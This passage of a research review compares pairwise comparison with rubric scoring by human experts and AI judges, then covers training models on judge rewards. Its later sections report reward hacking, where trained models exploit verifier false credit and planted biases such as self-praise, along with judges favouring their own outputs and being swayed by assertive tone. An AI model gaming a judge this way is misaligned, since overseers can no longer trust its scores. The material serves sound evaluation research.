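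Comparison can be far slower when the work is more complex. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had experts from 44 occupations compare AI work with a human professional's work on the same task. The tasks come with reference files and call for spreadsheets, slides or designs as well as text. A comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first look at a task took 109 minutes. The main results use nine comparisons per model for each of 220 tasks, so evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time at an hour each.

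In GDPval, two experts judging the same output agreed only 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. An autograder built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to hide which system had produced each output, but some outputs contained clues. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

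### Losing to a professional is not the same as failing

A win rate against human work has a fixed reference point, so it can show how close a model is to a professional, but not how much of the model's work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by asking other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

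By subtraction, experts called the losing work acceptable in about 48% of the ratings. They preferred it in another 23%, so roughly seven in ten ratings of GPT-5's losses described work that was at least usable. An overseer who treated every loss as a failure would badly underestimate the model. An overseer could also overestimate it, because a model can win against poor human work. And because a loss counts the same whether the work is slightly less detailed or dangerous, a rise in the win rate could hide an increase in catastrophic errors. In the second set of ratings, experts placed each piece in a named category, which showed how good or bad the work was when the comparisons had not.

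Later work has nevertheless used the win rate to measure success. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, using GDPval tasks and a small Gemini model as the judge. A system earns a task's dollar value if its output beats or ties the expert's, so acceptable work that loses earns nothing. The Gemini model's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%.

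The comparisons in GDPval did produce some reasons that a developer can act on, because the experts had to justify their choices in writing. When the team grouped these justifications, it found that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

### Ranking systems and judging single reports

The distinction between an overall preference and a specific fault is clearest for research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark whose autograder scores reports on computer-science questions. It scores each report on whether it covers the necessary points, its paragraphs are relevant, its citations support its claims, and its claims have enough support. The team asked five experts to rank reports by overall preference, three at a time, and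 checked how well the autograder's scores matched their rankings.

The match was moderate for ranking the six systems that wrote the reports, with a correlation of 0.40 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Six is a small number of systems, and leaving out one of them raised the correlation to 0.70. For single reports, the correlation was only 0.25. The experts' overall preferences were a particularly poor check on separate criteria, agreeing with the autograder's relevance scores on only 34.5% of pairs.

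The team then asked experts to judge the same four qualities directly. On questions close to the experts' own fields, their agreement with the autograder about coverage rose from 25.0% to 58.3%. An expert may prefer a report for its citations even though it covers less, so an overall choice is weak evidence about coverage. This part of the study included only 60 pairs, but it supports asking judges directly about the specific fault being checked.

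Judges took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports overall, or about 16 minutes per report. When they judged each quality first, which gave reasons for the ranking, they took 90 minutes, or 30 per report. Ranking three reports together gives three pairwise verdicts, but judges read each report only once. This avoids some of the repeated reading that makes comparison slow for long work.

Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases where only one expert declared a tie. Half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, so it seems those cases were given full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

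The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's rankings followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether claims had enough support. Researchers found the same pattern among judges of student essays. Pooling such experts' rankings averages their priorities, which may suit a public leaderboard better than it suits a user who cares only about citations.

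### Translators who marked errors side by side

A machine translation study allows a closer comparison of the methods, because the same people judged the same work in three ways. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. In the usual method, a translator reads one translation and marks each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. This resembles a rubric made up only of deductions. In the second method, translators marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which translation was better, or that the two were about the same.

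Three translators judged each translation by all three methods. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

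Choosing the better of two translations was hardly more consistent than marking errors in one translation at a time. The only large gain in consistency was in the German data, when translators marked errors with both versions in view. Song and colleagues suggest that judges who only choose must weigh accuracy against style without notes, while judges who have marked the errors can see the reasons for their choice.

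Seeing two translations together also made the error records more consistent. When both Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in 27% of cases when they saw the translations separately and 67% when they saw them side by side. Side by side, they also found more serious accuracy errors in that language pair, including some they had missed before. Seeing two pieces together may therefore help a judge notice faults, especially when only one piece has them, even though it did not improve judgments of which GCSE essay was better. The order of the work may have contributed to these differences, since the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024.

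Simple choice, the cheapest of the three methods, ranked translation systems nearly as well as the others. All three methods ranked the same system higher in each of the five Chinese-to-English pairs. In one of the five English-to-German pairs, simple choice reversed the order, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The team estimates that simple choice costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. However, it produced ties more often, which makes small differences between systems harder to detect.

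Comparison had a stronger result with art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts' rank orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparison and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. Each expert made about 24 comparisons per painting but gave only one rating, which gives comparison an advantage, but the team reports that comparison still led when the numbers of judgments were equal. The ratings helped to fix the scale, because paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on served as anchors. Without those anchors, two statistical methods produced noticeably different scores from the same comparisons.

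Paintings may suit comparison unusually well because a judge can take in a whole painting almost at once, as with Thurstone's handwriting samples. Comparison's advantage was considerable for paintings and slight for translations, which fits that explanation, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

### When ratings contradict choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an older study of chatbot answers, is often cited as evidence that the two methods contradict each other. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better answer in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The converted ratings matched the direct choices in only 40.6% of 500 pairs. GPT-3.5 was about equally inconsistent as an autograder.

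In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of pairs, which is unsurprising when a 7-point scale has to separate two similar answers. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the 41.5% where both produced a winner.

Much of the disagreement between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice matched the verdict of three others who used the same method, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0 / 2). Switching methods therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching judges. The choice of method may still have affected some verdicts. In one example, people who compared two answers found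 one dull and preferred the more informative one, but people who rated that answer by itself marked it down for being too dense and not following the instructions.

The choice of method also affected which model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the selected answers with those of a stronger model, the choice-trained reward model's selections won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and randomly selected answers 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained reward model came out ahead by less than one percentage point. The systems in this experiment are long out of date, but the risk applies to any developer who collects training data and test results by the same method. The model may score well partly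 because it has learned to produce the qualities that method tends to reward.

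## How do the two methods behave when a model is the judge?

When a language model judges student essays, its comparisons usually match human marks better than the scores it gives to single essays. But an irrelevant change of tone affects its comparisons more than its scores, and its comparisons are also more biased towards its own output. These findings matter for human oversight because many overseers now supervise an autograder instead of reading most of the work themselves.

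The main reason to use a model as the judge is that it saves time and money. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimate that an autograder took less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders did. No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments in a school assessment and teachers the other 10%. But early results from a British trial suggest that AI marking may not save academics any time in the long run if they stay in control of it (Times Higher Education, *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026).

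Some findings about human judges may not apply to autograders. Comparison saves people the time they would spend choosing a mark, but the cost of running a model depends mostly on how much text it processes. If an autograder ranks 100 reports with ten comparisons per report, it has to judge 500 pairs. Autograders commonly judge each pair in both orders as a precaution, which takes 1,000 calls with two reports in each, so the model processes every report 20 times. With a rubric, it processes each report once to give a single score, or 12 times to check 12 criteria in separate calls.

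Differences in severity between judges matter less for ranking if one autograder scores every report, because scoring them all equally harshly doesn't change their order.

Pooling judgments helps less with models than with people, because it works best when judges make different mistakes. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that when models graded the same answer again, 73% of the repeated gradings were identical. Adding other models brings less variety than adding other people. In a University of Cambridge study of 761 undergraduate psychology essays, different models' marks were much closer to each other than to the human marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam study in which three examiners split over a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's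 reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible.

### Position bias

A judge comparing two pieces may also favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, a bias that cannot arise when it sees one piece at a time. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had five models compare student essays and ran every pair in both orders. Mistral 7B, a small, now old model, gave inconsistent verdicts on 51.4% of pairs, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

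Shibata and Miyamura counted every inconsistent pair as a tie, but Mistral's comparisons still produced scores that agreed with human marks better than its direct scores did, so the consistent half of its verdicts must have been informative. Running both orders cancels a fixed preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgments and does not make the judge better at telling two pieces apart.

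### Student essays

The essay studies measure agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Shibata and Miyamura tested three methods on a public collection of American school essays. The judge gave each essay one overall score, scored several traits separately, or compared pairs of essays.

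| Judge | One overall score | Separate trait scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 |

Every model judged essays better by comparison than by rubric scoring, and comparison nearly eliminated the differences between models. With comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o. This suggests that the weaker models could tell good essays from bad ones but could not give them sensible scores.

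Two other differences also favoured comparison. First, direct scoring used one judgment per essay, while comparison used 5,000 pairs. If each essay question had its own 5,000 pairs, as the description implies, every essay appeared in about 55 or more. Second, a small neural network turned the comparison verdicts into scores based on each essay's text, so a verdict on one essay also affected the scores of similar essays.

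The second difference is the scale. Shibata and Miyamura stretched the comparison scores so that the worst essay got the lowest possible mark and the best essay the highest, while the model gave its direct scores on the rubric's own scale. Kappa is lower when a judge is too harsh or bunches marks in the middle, even if the order is right. Models tend to bunch their marks. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, AI marking of the psychology essays compressed marks towards the middle and matched the correct degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. On a set of essays by learners of English, Llama 3.1 8B's direct scores had a kappa of 0.021, barely above chance, while its comparisons reached 0.633. Some of that gap probably comes from the scale, just as rescaling examiners' marks closed part of the gap in Benton and Gallacher's study.

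An earlier experiment shows that the result can depend heavily on the essays. Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, gave GPT-4 the rubric under both methods and tested it on about 30 essays per trait. Comparison raised the average kappa from 0.567 to 0.674, close to the 0.734 between human raters. Nearly all of the gain came from essays by 12- and 13-year-olds, where kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.61. In the other set, by pupils three years older, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.74.

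The rubric for the younger pupils averaged 66 words per trait, and the one for the older pupils 543. A more detailed rubric may not remove the need for comparison. When Kim and Jo had GPT-4 expand the short rubric, its scores barely improved (0.40 and 0.44 for two expanded versions). The two sets also differed in essay length and in the number of marks available, so the rubric may not explain the difference in results.

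No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports a similar result from practice. When the company asked models for marks, they made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with people. It then switched to comparisons, which agreed well with human judgments. The company sells AI-assisted comparative judgment and advertises 82% to 83% agreement between its AI and human decisions. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* gives figures for English of 80% to 85% for AI and 85% to 90% for teachers, and 77% for AI in a history trial. The article calls AI marking more consistent than human judgment, but its English figures show higher agreement for teachers. Agreement rates also depend on the pairs, since any judge will agree with people when an excellent essay is paired with a terrible one.

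Under the company's mix of 90% AI and 10% human judgments, each piece of writing appears in two human comparisons. Over thousands of pieces, that is enough to estimate how often the AI agrees with teachers. Two comparisons are far too few to rescore any single piece, since Walland and Benton found a reliability of only 0.38 with four human comparisons per essay. Teachers could therefore detect an autograder that is generally poor, but they would probably miss one that misjudges a particular pupil.

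### Distractors

Agreement with human marks on ordinary essays doesn't show how a model judge behaves when style is a poor guide to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with three distractors: an assertive tone, dense and elaborate wording, and a flattering or overly agreeable manner.

In one experiment, model judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to add one of three distractors, with instructions to leave the facts alone, including any errors. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewrite reversed the order of the scores in only about 9% of cases. The rates were similar for all three distractors. Larger judges did no better. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge switched in 33% of comparisons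 and the 70-billion-parameter one in 38%.

A second test used responses that all followed their formatting instructions, which a program could verify. The researchers told the judges to assess only the formatting, so a tie was the right verdict. Scoring the responses separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparing them produced ties in 2% to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

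The judges were four small and mid-sized open models from the Llama and Qwen families, all now well behind the best models. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias. The levels of the 1-to-7 scale had no descriptions, so the judges were scoring pointwise without a rubric.

A coarse scale can also make scores look steadier than they are. Suppose two answers deserve 5.1 and 5.0, and an assertive tone makes the weaker one seem 0.3 points better. The tone reverses the comparison, but both scores still round to 5. The same rounding would hide a real difference of 0.3. Uehara (2026) met this problem in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, where a model scored the fluency of 130 learners of English. Many learners got the same score, and separating them took a finer measure based on speech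 timing.

Coarseness doesn't explain everything. In a third test, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them. Both methods were good at identifying the better response when neither response had a distractor. When the faulty response was more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions. The separate scores stayed accurate. The scale was therefore fine enough to register a single broken instruction, even in a more assertive response.

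The effect also appeared in rankings of whole models. Making the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive moved those models sharply up a ranking based on comparisons, but the shifts were smaller in a ranking based on scores.

A model's comparisons can also be intransitive. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B, well below the 25% expected from random choices. Distractors are the more serious problem for an overseer, because a judge that always prefers the more assertive answer is consistent, so checking for intransitivity would not reveal the bias.

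Scoring answers separately does not protect against deliberate manipulation. *SoK* cites research in which attempts to manipulate rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. It also cites a study in which comparison resisted one kind of manipulation better than absolute scoring did.

### Self-preference

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether autograders favour their own outputs on yes/no criteria by having each of 12 models judge the outputs of all 12. They began with criteria that a program can check and looked only at those that an output had failed. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

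On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most ratios were small and only two were statistically reliable. On code, where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, the ratio was about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean it made many errors. A judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

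No program can check the health answers in HealthBench, so the team used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than that reference, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. A gap of 4 points can decide which of two leading models ranks first. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points for faults than on those that award points, and stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. An overseer who relies on the deductions to catch unsafe answers should therefore use a judge from a different model family.

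The team also used the formatting task to compare methods. Open-weight judges applied the same criteria in four ways: checking one criterion at a time, checking all the criteria together, giving the overall fraction met, and comparing two outputs. Self-preference was clearly strongest when judges compared two outputs, perhaps because a judge recognises its own output more easily beside another model's. It was slightly stronger when judges checked one criterion at a time than when they checked all of them together.

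A panel of judges reduces the problem but does not remove it. When five models from different families voted on the code criteria, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20 to 4. The models made some of the same mistakes, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of them make.

### What a rubric does for an autograder

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of giving a model a rubric, using four sets of work that experts had scored: school essays, written answers about biology, records of AI agents working on a biology task, and responses to harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the expert score, as a fraction of the scale. The simplest design, one prompt containing the whole rubric, generally had the lowest error.

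Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria usually made the scores less accurate. With GPT-4o as the judge, error rose from 0.119 to 0.155 on the essays and from 0.105 to 0.196 on the harmful requests. But a model wrote those smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples. For the biology questions, experts wrote lists of required points. Checking these points one by one did not significantly increase the error with GPT-4.1 (0.144 against 0.120), and it reduced the error from 0.263 to 0.155 with a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study is therefore evidence against splitting criteria automatically, but not against checklists written by specialists, such as HealthBench's.

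The best autograder also came closer to the experts' essay scores than non-expert people did, by 3 percentage points. On the biology answers, the difference was not significant. Each result is based on only three people, so it is weak evidence about non-experts in general. Dev and colleagues did not test comparative judgment, and their judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

Lin tested whether scores depend on which model applies a fixed rubric. Six judges, two inexpensive models each run at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the judge explained 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same marks.

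The "rubric" in Lin's title includes the official answer as well as the criteria, and the official answer accounted for most of the rubric's effect on agreement between judges. Lin removed each part in turn for 12 of the questions and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without either part, it fell to 0.628, marks became more generous, and judges that reasoned for longer came closer to the original scores. This last condition is the most relevant to work with no answer key, and the choice of judge still matters there.

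The essay questions had no official answer, and the judges barely distinguished between the six essays on each question. Even with a 26-level rubric, the scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks. Lin had no human markers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

Lin found no self-preference, unlike Pombal and colleagues. This may be because Lin's judges had the official answers and could check a response without solving the problem. Whether code passes a test is just as objective, but the judge has to work out what the program will do. Self-preference may therefore depend less on whether a criterion is objective than on how hard it is to check. Lin's experiment included only one model from each family, which is too few to settle the question.

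### Language changes the score but not the order

Severity is again a problem when an autograder works in several languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four judges were language models that scored from 1 to 5 with a rubric, and four were reward models. The language models' average scores differed by about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and French and Italian some of the lowest. Scores were generally higher for languages with less text on the web.

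The usual accuracy check doesn't reveal this. It tests whether a judge scores the better of two answers higher, and these judges often did so more than 90% of the time. Both answers in a pair are in the same language, so any extra generosity raises both scores equally and cancels out, as an examiner's severity does in comparative judgment.

When responses must meet a pass mark, differences in a judge's average score between languages affect which ones are accepted. Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages so that half of the responses would pass. In a safety test, one reward model then accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ordered 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 mini also had a gap of 14 to 20 percentage points between the most and least accepted languages. Correcting for each language's average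 score reduced the gaps by 61% on average.

Comparison would avoid the problem only if both outputs were in the same language. A judge comparing a Hindi report with an English one could still favour the Hindi one, much as the International Baccalaureate's examiners had trouble comparing Spanish and English essays.

### What each study held fixed

The essay studies favour comparison, and the studies of distractors and self-preference favour separate scores. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the number of judgments. Shibata and Miyamura compared one direct score per essay with dozens of pooled comparisons, so their result may come more from pooling than from seeing two essays together. Benton and Gallacher found that pooling explained the advantage with human examiners, and their pseudo-comparisons would allow the same check on an autograder. Tripathi and colleagues compared single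 verdicts with single scores. Pooling would not have corrected the comparisons in their tests, because a preference for assertive answers biases every verdict in the same direction.

The relation between style and quality also differed. In ordinary school essays, fluent and confident writing tends to earn higher marks, so a judge that prefers it will often agree with human markers. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately separated style from quality, so the same preference could make a judge more accurate on school essays and less accurate on their rewritten answers. The legal work that Yang and colleagues used is more like the essays, because better outputs were nearly always longer, and their autograders did better with comparative judgment.

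When the judge has a rubric under both methods, studies disagree about which is more accurate. Both essay studies found an advantage for comparison, but *SoK* reports that on US exams, a model that compared answers with the rubric in view did only as well as one that scored them against it. Shared criteria also do not remove the difference in bias. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' formatting test had the same criteria under both methods and still favoured their own outputs most when they compared. Comparison by a model is therefore riskiest when the judge or a related model wrote one of the two outputs. It is safer for ranking work by people or unrelated models, if the overseer also checks that the ranking holds when the style of the outputs changes.

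## What happens when a model is trained on the judgments?

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model's outputs change, and a judge that rated the original outputs accurately may misjudge the new ones. Each update makes answers like the highly rated ones more common, whereas marking an essay leaves it unchanged. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the model will write more answers of that kind, so a mistake that affected a few answers at the start can later affect most of them.

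Most recent studies of rubric rewards train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers all deserve 0.6, but the judge wrongly credits one with meeting a criterion and gives it 0.8. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so this answer has an advantage of +1.5 and the others have −0.5 each. The judge's one mistake determines the whole update, even though the judge scored the other three answers correctly.

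Random mistakes do less harm, because they favour different kinds of answer each time and tend to cancel out. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. In these terms, a model hacks the reward when only the bias grows.

### How judgments become rewards

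Developers usually fit a preference-based reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. A neural network computes each answer's score from its text, so the model can also score answers that nobody has compared. The network learns whatever features distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and a developer can't easily tell whether its scores reflect accuracy or length.

Studies of rubric rewards call the autograder that checks the criteria a verifier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as follows:

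reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

In the HealthBench example, an answer earns 14 of 20 points and contains an error worth −6, so HealthBench scores it 0.40. In this formula the total weight is 26, so the reward is 14 / 26 = 0.54. Without the error, the reward would be 20 / 26 = 0.77.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 16 answers to each medical question, and each question had an average of 7.5 criteria. If the verifier checks each criterion separately, it must give an average of 120 verdicts per question, or about 2.4 million for one pass through 20,000 questions. Developers often choose a verifier that is cheap to run because it has to give so many verdicts.

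### The case for rubrics and checklists

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Compared with training on a plain score from 1 to 10, training with rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The study shows that rubrics improve pointwise scoring, but it had no baseline trained on preferences, so it doesn't show that they beat comparison.

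A smaller experiment compared judging methods to find where the gain came from. A model trained on a judge's plain scores got 23.9% on HealthBench questions, and one trained on scores from a judge that also saw a reference answer got 31.7%. Training with a rubric written without a reference answer did about as well (32.0%), and training with a rubric written from one did best (35.9%). In the best method, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score instead of adding up points, much like the single-prompt design that Dev and colleagues found most accurate.

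*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists more directly with preference-trained reward models. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions and scored two answers to each instruction, item by item. The team used the total scores only to pick the better answer, then trained on the resulting pairs by direct preference optimization. They also did the same kind of training with answers picked by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, so the training runs differed mainly in how the better answer was picked.

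| Source of the choices | Reasoning pairs ordered correctly | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 98.1% | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 97.3% | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 88.5% | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first column of figures shows accuracy on fixed answer pairs with known preferences. Both reward models ordered the reasoning pairs better than the checklists did, but training on the reward models' choices made the model worse at FollowBench, which tests whether an answer meets every stated requirement. Only training on checklist judgments improved results on all four benchmarks in the table and on a fifth, IFEval. High accuracy on fixed pairs therefore did not reliably indicate how useful a judge would be for training.

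The results also depended on the test. Checklists did best on benchmarks that check requirements, and Skywork did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar match between training and test methods with much older models.

### Comparing and scoring with the same judge

Comparison suits GRPO in one respect, because GRPO learns only from score differences among answers to the same prompt. If a rubric scores all eight answers at 0.75, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that pointwise totals separate answers poorly and can still be gamed, and it trains on rubric-guided comparisons instead.

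Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, trained the same model with four existing rewards based on comparisons and six based on pointwise rubric scores, using one judge throughout. Models trained with the comparison rewards averaged 57.8 to 61.8 across four benchmarks, and those trained with the pointwise rewards averaged 52.7 to 56.1. But about 90% of the gap came from newer versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which also compare answers. On the other two benchmarks, the average difference was only 1 to 1.5 points.

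In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports. After two passes through the data, the model scored 50.6 when trained on comparisons between every pair of reports and 41.2 when trained on criterion-by-criterion scores. Training on a single overall score per report gave 32.1, no better than before training. But another method that scores each report individually, and rescales each criterion separately before combining the scores, reached 50.7. The weakness of individual scoring may therefore lie largely in how the scores are combined.

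The team's own method, repeated knockout tournaments, gave erratic results. In groups of four, it scored 53.6 with two repeats, 46.0 with three and 55.1 with eight. There is no obvious reason for three to be so much worse than two, so single training runs may vary by several points. In both this study and Shen and colleagues' study, the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the finished models, so the grades would not reveal whether the models had learned to fit that judge's preferences.

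Comparison also takes longer. Eight reports make 28 pairs, and training on all of them took 88.6 hours, against 11.5 for pointwise scoring. The reward from comparison also can't show whether the model is improving, because the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good the answers are.

### Credit that the answer did not earn

A rubric reward can mislead in two ways, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured each separately. The verifier may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, judged the answers.

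On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. Every 25 steps during training, the team examined the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous check. The share of these apparent gains, by weight, that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science by the end of training.

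With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.316. False credit still rose when larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with the weak verifier.

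The panel consists of models, so the team also compared it with human experts' pass or fail verdicts. On a measure that averages performance on passes and fails, with 100 as perfect, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 in medicine, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. A gap of four points on fixed answers therefore went with a very different result in training. (The strong verifier may also share some errors with the panel, which would make its record look cleaner than it was.)

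Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated implied content as stated, or accepted content that was merely on topic. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for such mistakes by taking 1,000 credited answers and having another model delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the edits removed only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively.

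Real judges have many biases at once, so Wang and colleagues studied one at a time by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself. In six of eight training runs, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. This reward hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. Length may therefore be an easy bias for a model to find, since better answers are often longer. However, the bonus was worth half the normal scale, which is probably more than most natural biases.

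In these runs, an overseer who relied on Arena-Hard would also have missed the damage from the planted bias. One model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a model trained the same way without the bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits.

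### What the rubric leaves out

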